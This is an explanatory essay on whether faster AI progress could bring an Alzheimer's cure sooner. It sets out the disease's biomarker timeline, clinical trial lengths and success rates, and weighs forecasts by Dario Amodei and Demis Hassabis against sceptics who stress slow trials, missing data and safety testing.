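# Will faster AI mean faster medicine? The case of a cure for Alzheimer's disease

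## Alzheimer's disease and how a drug for it is tested

Alzheimer's disease is a slow degenerative brain disease and the most common cause of dementia, a decline in memory, thinking and everyday abilities that eventually leaves people unable to look after themselves. According to the World Health Organization's fact sheet *Dementia* (2026), 57 million people were living with dementia in 2021, and nearly 10 million more develop it each year. Alzheimer's may contribute to 60–70% of cases. This share is imprecise because many patients have more than one brain disease at once. Age is the strongest known risk factor, although up to 9% of dementia cases begin before 65.

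Some people building artificial intelligence expect it to end most diseases within a decade or so. Others think a cure for Alzheimer's will be delayed by long human trials, poor understanding of the disease, and the need for funding and regulatory approval, and that better algorithms won't do much to shorten the delay. A third group expects AI to help a great deal if data, trials and funding grow along with it. Judging these views requires some knowledge of how the disease progresses and what a company must do to show that a drug for it works.

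### How the disease unfolds

In 1901 the German physician Alois Alzheimer met Auguste Deter, a 51-year-old hospital patient in Frankfurt who could not recall her husband's name. After she died five years later, he examined her brain and found deposits of an odd substance, along with tangles of fibres where nerve cells had been. Stanford Magazine's *The Search* (2026) describes the deposits as plaques, sticky clumps of a protein called amyloid that build up across the brain early in the illness, and the tangles as twisted bundles of another protein, tau. The tangles appear later, inside nerve cells, in the regions that the disease damages most, including the hippocampus, which forms memories. As plaques and tangles spread, nerve cells lose their connections to one another, and patients lose memory and judgment. Researchers still dispute whether amyloid drives the disease or mostly accompanies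 it.

Doctors no longer have to wait for an autopsy to see plaques and tangles. A PET scan can show either in a living person by detecting a radioactive tracer that sticks to one of the proteins, and tests of spinal fluid or blood can find traces of the same proteins. These are biomarkers, measurable signs in the body that track a disease.

Biomarkers let researchers estimate when each change in the sequence occurs. *Estimating the time course of biomarker changes in Alzheimer's disease* (Raket, Pichet Binette and colleagues, 2025) used records from 1,448 people in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative and 2,088 in Sweden's BioFINDER study. Participants were typically followed for only three or four years, so the researchers aligned the short records on a common time axis to form a single curve, with year zero at the point where an amyloid scan turns positive. Amyloid in the spinal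 fluid becomes abnormal about a year before that. A blood marker of altered tau follows two to three years after year zero, and tangles begin to show on scans at around year eight. Scores on memory and thinking tests leave the normal range between years 11 and 15. Shrinkage of the hippocampus becomes clear only around years 14 to 16, when patients are already in the early stages of dementia. The disease takes an estimated 20 to 25 years to progress from a positive scan to its end stage, and the first 7 to 11 of those years pass without symptoms.

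That timeline is a reconstruction, but a study with much longer follow-up supports it. *Biomarker Changes during 20 Years Preceding Alzheimer's Disease* (2024) followed Chinese participants for a median of 19.9 years. People who later developed Alzheimer's began to differ from those who did not in spinal-fluid amyloid 18 years before diagnosis, in one form of tau 11 years before, in hippocampal volume 8 years before and in cognition 6 years before. The gap between the first amyloid change and the first measurable cognitive decline was therefore about 12 years, similar to the gap in the Swedish and American data.

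The time between the first brain changes and symptoms is even longer in the rare inherited form, which accounts for less than 1% of cases. Mutations in any of three genes almost always cause this form, and at a fairly predictable age, so researchers can count back from the expected onset. Daniels, McDade and colleagues (2026), in *15 years of longitudinal genetic, clinical, cognitive, imaging, and biochemical measures*, report that plaques accumulate for 15 to 20 years before symptoms. The brain starts to change between one and two decades before the first symptoms or diagnosis, depending on the form of the disease and on which of those two points is used.

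Anyone testing a drug has to choose which stage of the disease to treat. Patients who already have memory problems are easy to find and will get measurably worse within a year or two, but they have had the disease for a decade. People with a positive scan and no symptoms are at an earlier and perhaps more treatable stage, but their memory scores may not fall for years, and some will never decline. In one Stanford study of cognitively healthy older people, about a quarter have raised amyloid. Frank Longo, a Stanford neurologist, estimates that about 5% of people with extensive plaques and tangles never show symptoms.

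### What doctors can prescribe in late 2026

The older drugs treat symptoms while the underlying disease continues. Donepezil and similar drugs, and memantine for more severe disease, can help patients think and function somewhat better for a while. No new class of drug of this sort has reached patients since 2004, according to the Alzheimer's Association's *Alzheimer's Disease Drug Development Pipeline is Growing in Size, Number and Variety* (2026).

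The newer drugs are antibodies, proteins that attach to amyloid and help the body clear it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved lecanemab (sold as Leqembi) in 2023 and donanemab (sold as Kisunla) in 2024, and thousands of Americans now receive them, according to the research charity BrightFocus. Both slow decline modestly in people with early disease, but some researchers doubt the benefit is large enough to matter to patients (Cassella, *Alzheimer's Is No Longer an Untreatable Disease, Major Report Concludes*, 2026). Biogen has withdrawn an earlier amyloid antibody, aducanumab (*Repurposed drug prioritization pipeline for a multi‐arm platform trial*, 2026). The FDA has approved no drug that targets the disease itself for people who have the biological signs of the disease but no symptoms, or for those with moderate to severe dementia.

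A cure for Alzheimer's disease would have to stop, reverse or prevent it, and none exists. Lecanemab and donanemab are treatments that only slow decline.

### From a target to a pharmacy

Drug development usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body (most often a protein) that researchers believe they can act on to change the course of a disease. Researchers screen thousands of compounds for ones that affect the target, refine the best, and test those in cells and animals to learn whether they are safe, whether they help, and how the body absorbs and disposes of them. *Harnessing AI to Accelerate Innovation in the Biopharmaceutical Industry*, a report from the Washington think tank ITIF, puts discovery and animal work together at five to six years.

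Human testing then comes in three phases. In Phase 1, people take the drug for the first time, usually healthy volunteers, mainly to test its safety and find the right dose. Phase 2 tests the drug in a few dozen to a few hundred patients and looks for early signs of benefit. Phase 3 enrols many more, often over a thousand in Alzheimer's, and is meant to prove the benefit. If it does, the company submits everything to a regulator such as the FDA, which decides whether the drug can go on sale.

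The history of one experimental drug, C31, gives a sense of the pace. Around 2000, Longo and Stephen Massa, a neurologist at the University of California, San Francisco, became interested in nerve growth factor, a natural protein that helps neurons survive. The protein is too large to pass from the blood into the brain, so they screened hundreds of thousands of small molecules by computer for one with some of the same effects, and found C31. It acts on a receptor that helps determine whether a neuron keeps or dismantles its connections. Longo co-founded a company in 2005 to develop the drug. C31 protected neuron-like structures in the laboratory and, Longo says, restored some lost connection points in mice. A 26-week Phase 2a trial (an early, smaller Phase 2) then tested it in 242 patients in five European countries. Brain scans and other tests gave hints that it might slow some aspects of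 the disease.

Phase 3 has not started. Longo expects the trial to need about 1,600 patients and hundreds of millions of dollars, and says approval could come within five years if it succeeds. That would be roughly three decades after the work began, and the computer was used near the start of that period.

### How a trial decides whether a drug works

If a patient takes a new drug and stays stable for a year, that is only weak evidence that the drug works, because some patients stay stable for a year without it. Trials therefore include a control group of similar patients who receive a placebo (an inert copy of the drug) or the usual care. Researchers assign patients to the groups at random, and in a well-run trial neither the patients nor their doctors know who is in which group. If the groups then differ by more than chance would explain, the drug caused the difference.

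Researchers must choose in advance the outcome on which they will compare the groups, called the endpoint. In trials for early Alzheimer's, it is commonly the Clinical Dementia Rating–Sum of Boxes (CDR-SB). A trained clinician interviews the patient and someone who knows the patient well, then rates six areas of life: memory, orientation, judgment, community affairs, home and hobbies, and personal care. Each area gets a score from 0 (no impairment) to 3 (severe impairment). The total ranges from 0 to 18, and a higher total means greater impairment.

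People who join trials in early disease tend to start at around 3 on the 18-point scale and worsen by about two points over eighteen months. If the control group worsens by 2 points and the treated group by 1.5, the drug has slowed decline by 25%, which sounds substantial. That is a difference of half a point, the smallest step a clinician can record in any one area. Both descriptions are correct, and much of the disagreement over the new antibodies is about which one is more informative.

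The scale also helps explain why the trials are long. Scores drift slowly and vary widely between patients, so detecting a modest benefit takes many patients and many months. One way around this is a surrogate endpoint, a biomarker that regulators accept in place of the outcome patients care about, as they accept lower blood pressure in place of fewer strokes. This is sound only if changing the biomarker reliably changes the outcome. The FDA gave aducanumab early, conditional approval because it clears amyloid, but researchers dispute whether clearing amyloid reliably helps patients. In current Alzheimer's trials, 57% use biomarkers to choose participants and 27% use them as a main outcome, according to NEWDIGS's *Drug Development Pipeline in Alzheimer’s Disease*.

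### The usual years and the usual odds

*Drug development in Alzheimer's disease* (2016) estimates how long each step takes for an Alzheimer's drug meant to change the course of the disease. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) analyses how often drugs get through the phases, using 10,954 development programmes across all diseases from 2014 to 2023, where a programme is one drug for one disease.

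| Step | Typical length, Alzheimer's | Share that go on to the next step, all diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 13 months | 47.3% |
| Phase 2 | 28 months | 28.0% |
| Phase 3 | 51 months | 55.0% |
| Regulator's review | 18 months | 91.8% (approved) |

The months add up to a little over nine years, or more than thirteen with the preclinical work. Development is no faster in medicine as a whole. IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) gives a median of 10 years for clinical development in 2025. IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug makers, attributes this partly to slow enrolment, gaps between trials and the length of the trials themselves.

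Multiplied together, these percentages mean that of 1,000 drugs that enter Phase 1, about 473 reach Phase 2, 132 reach Phase 3, 73 go to a regulator and 67 reach the market. For neurology, 53 reach the market. Companies abandon some drugs because they no longer expect to sell them, not because of a scientific failure.

Alzheimer's drugs have done far worse. Cummings, Morstorf and Zhong (2014), in *Alzheimer’s disease drug-development pipeline*, counted 413 trials of 244 compounds between 2002 and 2012. Fourteen of the compounds were still in Phase 3 at the time of the count, and one of the other 230 was approved, according to *Integration of biological avatars and digital twins for “ex vivo clinical trials”* (2026). Lecanemab and donanemab have since improved the record, though from a very low base.

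### Three meanings of faster medical progress

Claims that AI will speed up medicine can mean that more candidate drugs enter trials, that fewer of them fail, or that each one takes less time. Each of these changes would affect the date of a cure differently.

The number of candidate drugs for Alzheimer's has been growing without much help from AI. According to the Alzheimer's Association, 158 drugs were in 192 registered trials on 1 January 2026, 35% more drugs than a decade earlier. If each had the old 1 in 230 chance of approval, and if their outcomes were independent, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one would be approved. But drugs based on the same idea about the disease tend to fail together, so a hundred more of the same kind would raise that chance much less than this calculation implies. It is therefore good news that the mix has broadened. Amyloid drugs have fallen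 from 33% of the pipeline to about 20%, while drugs aimed at tau and drugs aimed at inflammation have each risen from 6% to about 20%. Each added candidate still needs its own patients, clinics and money.

Fewer failures would have a larger effect for the same number of trials. Most of the loss occurs in Phase 2. If its pass rate doubled to 56% and nothing else changed, 134 of every 1,000 drugs would reach the market instead of 67. That would require better predictive validity, meaning that results in cells, animals or computer models would have to predict results in people more often. But the overall success rate has been falling, with successive analyses since 2014 putting it at 10.4%, 9.6%, 7.9% and now 6.7%. Some of this decline is less bad than it looks because, as Chancellor points out, companies increasingly enrol patients in Phase 1 and check for early signs of benefit there, so weak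 drugs are stopped sooner and more cheaply. However, Phase 3 success has also slipped, and failures there cost the most.

Another way to speed up development is to spend less time on each candidate. Repurposing existing drugs is an established method. About a third of the Alzheimer's drugs in trials are already approved for another disease, so their safety is well known and much of the early work is done. For a new molecule, discovery and preclinical work takes five or six years. ITIF cites a 2023 projection by the Boston Consulting Group and the Wellcome Trust that AI could cut the time and cost of this work by 25 to 50%, which would save one to three years. Even eliminating this stage would leave the decade of trials, which has not been getting shorter. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) gives the length of clinical development as 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025.

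Testing more candidates and having fewer fail makes a round of trials more likely to produce a successful drug, so patients are less likely to wait for another round. A round gets shorter only if each candidate takes less time to test. A new drug that entered Phase 1 in December 2026 and moved at the 2025 median pace would finish clinical development in late 2036.

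## The view that AI will compress decades of medicine into years

Some leaders of AI companies expect Alzheimer's disease to be gone before a drug entering trials now would normally complete them. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, set out the fullest case for this in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei, who worked in biology and neuroscience before AI, calls his forecasts guesses that could easily be wrong, but he explains his reasoning step by step, so readers can accept some steps and reject others.

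### What Amodei means by powerful AI

The forecast concerns a system that did not exist in 2024, which Amodei calls "powerful AI". It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, including biology, programming and mathematics. It could do anything a person can do working remotely on a computer, and could spend days or weeks on a task without supervision. It would have no body, but it could direct laboratory robots or people to run experiments. The computers used to train it could run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed, on separate problems or together. Amodei describes these copies together as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

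Amodei's five to ten years start when such a system exists. In 2024 he thought it might arrive as early as 2026 or might take much longer.

Amodei then asks how much this intelligence would achieve. He rejects both the idea that it would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little because slow experiments and human institutions would hold everything up. Economists call the extra output a business gets from one more worker or machine the marginal return to labour or capital. That return depends on what else is available. An air force that is short of planes, for example, gains little from hiring more pilots. Amodei proposes thinking about intelligence in the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task and what runs short once intelligence is plentiful.

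Amodei lists many things that would limit how much AI can speed up research. Cells and animals grow at a fixed speed, and scientists often have to finish one experiment before they can design the next. Sometimes the data does not exist. Particle physicists, for example, have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that nobody can predict them far ahead. Laws and habits also slow research, including the legal requirements for clinical trials, and physical laws set fixed limits. Amodei thinks slow experiments, poor data and complexity are the main obstacles in biology, and that human rules add to them once trials begin.

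He thinks many of these limits will loosen over time. For example, AI might help scientists invent a laboratory method that replaces an animal experiment, or make human trials cheaper or less necessary. He expects progress to be slow at first, then speed up as researchers and AI systems find ways around more of the obstacles.

### From ten times the discoveries to a century of progress

Many biologists doubt that AI can do much for their field because it can analyse data but cannot produce more or better data. Amodei answers that he means a "virtual biologist" that chooses the experiments, has robots or people carry them out, and invents new ways of measuring. He largely agrees with the doubters about AI that only analyses data.

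Amodei estimates that biology sees about one major discovery a year and that these discoveries drive more than half of its progress. Most are general tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely. His examples include genome sequencing, better microscopes, mRNA vaccines and CRISPR, a technique for editing genes. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast if there were many more talented researchers.

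He offers three reasons. A small number of scientists make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many of the discoveries could also have come sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that it could be used for general gene editing. Finally, the successful projects were often small and poorly funded, so money alone does not explain their success.

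These reasons are suggestive but not conclusive. People remember the small projects that succeeded and forget the many that failed, and a scientist with one great discovery can more easily get staff and money for a second. Amodei also notes that some discoveries, such as mRNA vaccines, came late because other scientists did not support the work. More intelligence would not obviously have fixed that. The CRISPR example is stronger, since the facts were available for decades before anyone connected them.

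Amodei's main forecast, which he derives from the tenfold rate, is 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". The total depends on how much the rest of biology speeds up. If half of all progress speeds up tenfold and the other half does not speed up, overall progress is about 5.5 times as fast, which gives 55 years of progress in ten years. A full century in ten years requires the other half to speed up tenfold too. Amodei expects this because he thinks most other advances follow from the major discoveries.

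The speedup is much smaller if each advance has to wait for the one before it. Suppose half the time behind each advance goes to discovery and half to experiments and trials that AI cannot speed up. Making discovery ten times as fast would then make the whole process only 1.8 times as fast, giving 18 years' worth of progress in ten. Amodei accepts that some delays are unavoidable, so he doubts that AI could deliver a century of progress in a single year. But he believes most major discoveries do not depend on one another, so scientists could pursue many at once and the waiting times would overlap. Progress on Alzheimer's therefore depends largely on whether researchers can test many good ideas at once or must learn from one failed trial before designing the next.

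### What he expects for Alzheimer's and for trials

Amodei thinks there is a good chance that fairly simple measures could eventually prevent Alzheimer's once scientists understand the disease. He acknowledges that researchers have had great trouble finding the cause and that the role of amyloid seems very complex. But he thinks this kind of problem can be solved with better measuring tools that isolate one biological effect from everything else going on. He warns that damage already done may be very difficult to reverse. People who already have dementia might therefore gain little.

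This forecast has less support than his forecasts for other major diseases. Deaths from heart disease have fallen by more than half, and the death rate from cancer has dropped by about 2% a year for decades, so he can suggest that AI would speed up those declines. Alzheimer's has no such decline, and the forecast rests on his judgement that better measurement is what the field lacks. Today's scans and blood tests have not settled what drives the disease, so the new tools would have to show its causes, not just the presence of a protein.

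Amodei also considers clinical trials, which could make his forecast wrong even if the biology went well. He blames bureaucracy for some of their slowness, but argues that much of it comes from testing drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, and he says the situation is similar for Alzheimer's drugs. Such small benefits take huge studies to detect and make it hard for regulators to decide whether a drug is worth the harm. A drug that works very well avoids much of this. For example, regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks they arguably should have taken about two.

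Amodei suggests that a drug might need about one year from end to end, and that researchers would need only "a few tries". Three rounds of testing would then fit easily into a decade, whereas at the current median of ten years each they would take thirty years. The compressed century therefore needs much shorter trials as well as faster discovery, at least for any disease that researchers do not cure at the first attempt. In February 2026 Amodei again suggested that trials might take one year, but critics reject this for a disease that worsens as slowly as Alzheimer's.

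He also hopes that better animal and cell models, or simulations, will predict more accurately what happens in people, so that fewer rounds of trials are needed. That would save time even if each trial took as long as it does now.

### Hassabis and *AI 2027*

Demis Hassabis gives a similar date, based on a narrower argument. He co-founded Google DeepMind and won a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. In a 2025 interview with CBS News, he said that the end of disease was within reach, "maybe within the next decade". He said that designing one drug takes an average of ten years and billions of dollars, and that AI might cut the time to months or even weeks. In February 2026 he told Fortune that moving drug discovery from the laboratory into computer simulation could make it 1,000 times more efficient.

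Even if AI could design molecules instantly, the trials would still take a decade. Instant design would bring a cure closer mainly if the molecules were also much better, so that fewer failed in patients.

Hassabis has a direct financial interest in this, as founder and chief executive of Isomorphic Labs, which was spun out of Google to design drugs with AI. In November 2026 Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced that it had raised $5 billion. In February the company had hoped to begin clinical trials by the end of the year, but the November announcement still describes its first drugs as heading towards them. Its own programmes are in cancer and diseases of the immune system. Hassabis has not lengthened his forecast. In June 2026 he discussed DeepMind's aim of curing every disease within a decade in an interview with Roberto Nickson, *The AI Breakthrough That Will Change Everything* (2026).

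*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-writers published in April 2025, has a faster timetable. In the scenario, AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves far beyond human ability within a couple of years. In the more hopeful of the two endings, cures for many diseases arrive in 2029, together with fusion power and quantum computers. Kokotajlo leads a nonprofit forecasting group and has no drug or AI model to sell. But the medical claim is a small part of a story about AI in general, and it adds little to Amodei's argument about why biology would speed up.

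Some people in the drug industry also expect AI to speed up drug development, but by much less than the optimists do. Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, divides development time into three categories, according to The Decoder. He thinks AI could sharply cut two of them, which make up about 40% of the total. The third is the time that animals, cells and patients take to respond, and he expects it to shrink very little. Development would then take seven or eight years, and the share of drugs that succeed might double from 8% to 16%. A company would then need four independent candidates for an even chance of at least one success, instead of about nine. That would be a large gain for medicine, although Alzheimer's drugs have had far worse odds than the average drug. Narasimhan still regards choosing the right biological target as the biggest difficulty.

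### What the AI leaders say in 2026

In June 2026 Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which gives more attention to regulators. He expects AI to send many more candidate drugs into testing, with larger benefits and fewer side effects, and to produce new kinds of therapy. Drugs with larger effects can be tested in smaller, cheaper trials and can qualify for faster approval under current law. But he estimates that drugs usually take seven to eight years to get through the American and European systems, partly because regulators reasonably assume that most candidates fail. Without reform, he writes, AI will "simply jam or overload this system".

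His proposals are fairly specific. Regulators should decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept an AI simulation in place of a test, so that companies can use the method as soon as it works. He has several uses in mind:

- predicting how a drug moves through the body and what it does there
- predicting whether it is poisonous, in place of tests on several animal species
- choosing the dose
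- modelling the control group, so that a trial needs fewer volunteers
- developing surrogate endpoints, which he considers particularly important for ageing and for diseases that destroy nerve cells

The last of these matters most for preventing Alzheimer's. Amodei noted in 2024 that scientists might double the human lifespan within a decade and not yet know it, because nobody would have lived long enough to prove it. Alzheimer's prevention has the same problem on a smaller scale, because measurable cognitive decline begins about 12 years after the first amyloid changes. He also wants countries to harmonise their approval rules. These proposals make his forecast depend partly on government action, which he describes in the same essay as very slow compared with AI.

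In the June essay, he wrote that powerful AI was likely if the present trend continued for another year or two, which means 2027 or 2028. Adding his five to ten years puts the medical results between about 2032 and 2038.

On 15 August Amodei wrote on X that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including Anthropic, was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". He added that most people find talk of AI curing cancer deceptive, and that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer". In *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*, Constantin (2026) reports an OpenAI employee's reply that the drug industry constantly delivers advances and the public still distrusts it.

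Within two weeks of this admission, Amodei was again predicting that AI could help cure most diseases in five to ten years (The News International, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could cure most diseases*). By September he had a possible example of the kind of discovery his argument needs. Claude had found a molecular machine that may use a new mechanism for editing genes (Mion, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*). The history of CRISPR suggests some caution, because biologists knew of the natural system for decades before anyone turned it into a tool. If AI can also shorten the step from discovery to tool, the case for faster discovery becomes much stronger.

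Amodei made his boldest statement on 10 November, in a video for investors before Anthropic sold shares to the public. He said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in, he thought, less than a decade. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) contrasts this with a more cautious letter to investors, in which Anthropic's seven founders wrote that AI would speed up medicine, "potentially curing" such diseases. The founders also say that Claude can cut the writing of clinical trial reports from months to minutes, a real but small saving in a process that lasts a decade. Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called the ten-year timetable impossible.

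The video leaves out two parts of the 2024 argument. Elias Mercer, in EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026), points out that the earlier timetable depended on the arrival of powerful AI and that the goals differed between diseases. For Alzheimer's the goal was prevention, with a warning about people already ill, whereas a disease that is a relic of the past would have no patients left. The date has hardly changed. In 2024 Amodei imagined the results 7 to 12 years away, between 2031 and 2036, if AI advanced quickly.

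Amodei has a commercial interest in the claim. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, in one of the largest listings ever, and the company has started its own drug discovery programmes. In August, Axios' *AI turns to health care for an image fix* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic was using talk of health care and biology to reassure investors. Amodei has said that he spoke little about AI's benefits before 2024 partly because he feared sounding like a propagandist. He made the argument two years before the share sale, so the sale cannot explain why he holds the view, though it may help explain why the version for investors has fewer conditions. He also has a personal reason for his view. *At Anthropic's $81 Billion Nasdaq Debut, Dario Amodei Spoke About His Father* (Singh, 2026) recounts that on the morning of the listing he spoke about a medical breakthrough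 that came too late for his father.

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, has made similar promises and has a similar interest in making them. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in early November that AI would make significant progress in treating disease over the next 12 to 18 months, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026). That period ends between late 2027 and mid-2028. At the usual pace, a new Alzheimer's drug that entered Phase 1 in November 2026 would then be in Phase 2.

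## The view that an Alzheimer's cure waits on trials and biology

In 2025 Jacob Trefethen was funding medical research, including Alzheimer's trials, for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Friends in San Francisco, where he lives, often tell him that AI scientists will soon work out how to keep people from falling ill. He explained his doubts in a series of essays, including *AI will not suddenly lead to an Alzheimer's cure*, and argued the case at length that year on *Hard Drugs*, a podcast he presents with Saloni Dattani, who writes about medical research. The two hosts follow a drug from discovery to the patient and ask what AI could speed up at each step. Both conclude that AI won't cure all diseases within a decade, although Trefethen thinks he is more hopeful than the average scientist.

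Computer chips have become cheaper for decades, a trend known as Moore's law, but new drugs have become harder and more expensive to develop. People in the field call this Eroom's law, from "Moore" spelled backwards. Trefethen says many drug developers think the main obstacles come after discovery: unexpected side effects, expensive trials, difficult manufacturing and health systems that fail to get drugs to patients.

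### What AI could speed up

Dattani and Trefethen are most hopeful about the search for candidate drugs. Dattani points out that scientists often find a drug without understanding the disease. Around 1970 the Chinese scientist Tu Youyou searched more than 2,000 traditional remedies for something that worked against malaria, tested the promising ones and found artemisinin, now a standard treatment. Trefethen sees no reason why an AI model given the texts describing those remedies couldn't have suggested good candidates. He also expects AI to find new uses for existing drugs, many of which cost pennies to make.

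So the sceptics can accept that Alzheimer's may be treatable before anyone explains it, and still argue that a good suggestion is a long way from a treatment. Most suggestions fail, and AI can find patterns only in records it can read. Many useful observations are in doctors' notes, and drug companies keep private much of what they learned from failed drugs.

A better understanding of Alzheimer's would still help, but it is hard to get. The approved antibodies clear amyloid without curing anyone, so Trefethen thinks a simple version of the amyloid theory cannot be quite right. Dattani says that most research uses brain tissue from people who have died, and that the blood-brain barrier, which protects the brain from toxins in the blood, also keeps many drugs out. Fraudulent studies have probably slowed the field too, and she thinks AI could help detect them.

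Trefethen then argues the other side, imagining that millions of AI scientists debate the problem and design a safe ultrasound device for measuring the living brain. They might need only 12 monkeys and 17 measurements to learn what was going on. Dattani replies that someone would still have to get the monkeys and do the work, and that even very capable AI has little to reason from where nobody has collected data.

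Her reply shows there would be a delay, but not how long. An experiment on 12 monkeys might take a year or two. If AI chose such experiments well, researchers might learn a lot from a few of them, which is close to what Amodei means by a virtual biologist. The sceptics' case is stronger where the data takes many years to collect.

### Data that nobody has collected

Researchers usually first test a drug in a living animal by giving it to mice, which live only a few years and have very different brains from ours. Trefethen doubts that researchers can learn much from mouse models of Alzheimer's. One proposed alternative is the virtual cell, a computer model of everything happening inside a cell. In 2012 a Stanford team used data from thousands of papers to complete a model of a whole bacterium, one with only about 600 genes. The model updated once for every second of the bacterium's life, and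 Dattani notes that an enzyme may collide with other molecules something like 50,000 times in that second. A person has trillions of cells, and Alzheimer's involves many kinds of them interacting over decades.

AI has solved one large biological problem, predicting the shapes of proteins. But AlphaFold, the system that did it, learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures that laboratories had worked out by experiment over about fifty years. Cancer has no such archive, according to the AI publication Transformer, and the missing data has to be grown "at the pace of natural aging". AI also finds problems about single molecules the easiest, but these are the furthest from disease. Solving the molecular problem helps a lot with sickle cell anaemia, which comes from a fault in one molecule, but Alzheimer's has no single cause of that kind.

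Measuring many people briefly can replace some of the waiting. Researchers pieced together the 20-year course of Alzheimer's this way, from a few years of records per person. The method cannot show what a new drug does over 20 years, because nobody has been taking it that long.

Emilia Javorsky, a physician who directs the Futures Program at the Future of Life Institute, makes a broader version of the case about cancer. In an essay that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes with approval, she accuses Silicon Valley of "the hubris of outsiders" and says it has repeatedly failed in health care because it misunderstands what limits medical progress. According to the Center for Humane Technology's introduction to an interview with her, she also argues that AI companies use the promised cancer cure to justify a dangerous race. Her institute campaigns against that race, so she has a stake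 in the answer, as Amodei does.

Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis and a member of Anthropic's board, says AI will not cure cancer within a decade, according to Kahan (2026) in *Drug Giant's CEO Cools the Enthusiasm*. Narasimhan says we understand only about 5% of what happens in the human body. Nobody can measure that percentage, but he is using it to convey how much he thinks is still unknown. He is doubtful despite having a commercial interest in AI's success.

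### Why a better drug may still wait years

Every promising drug candidate must eventually be tested in people. Trefethen cites an estimate that only about 5% of Americans have ever taken part in a trial. Some never hear of one, and others can't afford the days off work. Alzheimer's trials have further deterrents. In trials he has funded, researchers wanted to sample participants' spinal fluid after two years to see whether the treatment was working. This requires a painful needle in the lower back, and fewer people signed up. Some trials switch to a blood test for some or all participants, which is easier on them but gives researchers less useful data. AI might match patients to trials more efficiently, but it cannot make them agree to have their spinal fluid sampled.

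Even when a trial has willing volunteers, researchers must wait for the disease to appear or progress in enough of them. In a trial of a vaccine against hepatitis C, a liver infection, researchers took six years to learn that the vaccine probably didn't work, because they had to wait until enough people in the placebo group caught the virus to allow a fair comparison. Similarly, researchers running an Alzheimer's trial must wait for the untreated group to decline.

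Trefethen accepts that a far better drug would change this. Imatinib, sold as Gleevec, worked so well against a cancer in Phase 2 that the FDA approved it before Phase 3 had finished. He hopes AI will help with trials mainly by producing more drugs that work this well.

In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Amodei that most trials fail because the drug does not work. Amodei replied with his one-year estimate, which rests on the same idea, that better drugs make for faster trials. *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, by Ruxandra Teslo, who writes about drug development, calls this common view flawed because a lack of intelligence is rarely the most important barrier. Teslo separates a trial's chance of success from its speed. AI could greatly raise the chance of success while leaving the speed almost unchanged.

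At their typical lengths, the three phases of Alzheimer's trials take more than seven and a half years. If AI became so good at design that every drug passed every phase, each one would still need those years unless companies also changed the trials. Perfect design would save the decades now lost to failed attempts, but it would not give patients a drug within one year. A drug as good as imatinib, however, would also shorten the trials.

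Teslo also distinguishes between trials that validate and trials that teach. If a trial only confirms what researchers already believe, a sufficiently good computer prediction could make most of it unnecessary. But researchers also learn unexpected things from trials. Dattani gives the example of xanomeline, a drug researchers tested in Alzheimer's patients in the 1990s. It didn't really slow their cognitive decline, but it reduced their hallucinations and delusions. Side effects such as vomiting halted its development until other scientists worked out that it acted on receptors in the gut as well as the brain. They combined it with a second drug that blocks the effect in the gut, and in 2024 the combination became an approved treatment for schizophrenia.

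Researchers also learned from the amyloid antibodies. Scientists had argued for decades over whether clearing amyloid would help patients, and they didn't find out that it helps modestly until they cleared it from living people. If Alzheimer's research still depends on surprises like these, cutting the number of trials could slow it down. Sceptics and optimists might agree on running more small, early trials that measure a great deal about each patient, since both would gain from them.

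### Safety takes the longest

Trefethen thinks AI will help less with safety than with any other part of testing. Part of the difficulty is that trials can be too small to detect rare harms. Dattani says the mRNA vaccines for COVID caused myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, in about 1 in 100,000 people. The trials enrolled 30,000 people or more, and a trial that vaccinated 15,000 had only about a 14% chance of including even one extra case. Longo's planned Phase 3 trial of C31 would have about 1,600 patients. If half of them took the drug and it seriously harmed 1 person in 1,000, researchers would expect to see less than one case.

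Larger trials can reveal rare harms, but they don't help with harms that take years to appear. Trefethen gives the example of a daily pill that prevents Alzheimer's but sometimes causes bleeding in the brain, in some cases only after two years. He says anything strong enough to protect the brain is also strong enough to damage it. He would hesitate to let an older relative take such a pill before anyone had taken it for five years, whatever an AI predicted about its safety.

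This objection matters most for prevention. Seriously ill people often accept uncertain risks because the alternative is worse, and regulators accept them too. Healthy people who may never develop dementia have much less reason to. But prevention is what Amodei forecast for Alzheimer's in 2024. If volunteers began taking a preventive pill in early 2027, nobody could have five years of safety data before early 2032. If the pill proved harmful and its successor entered trials only then, five years of data on the successor would not be available until 2037, near the end of the period in which Amodei's dates imply a cure.

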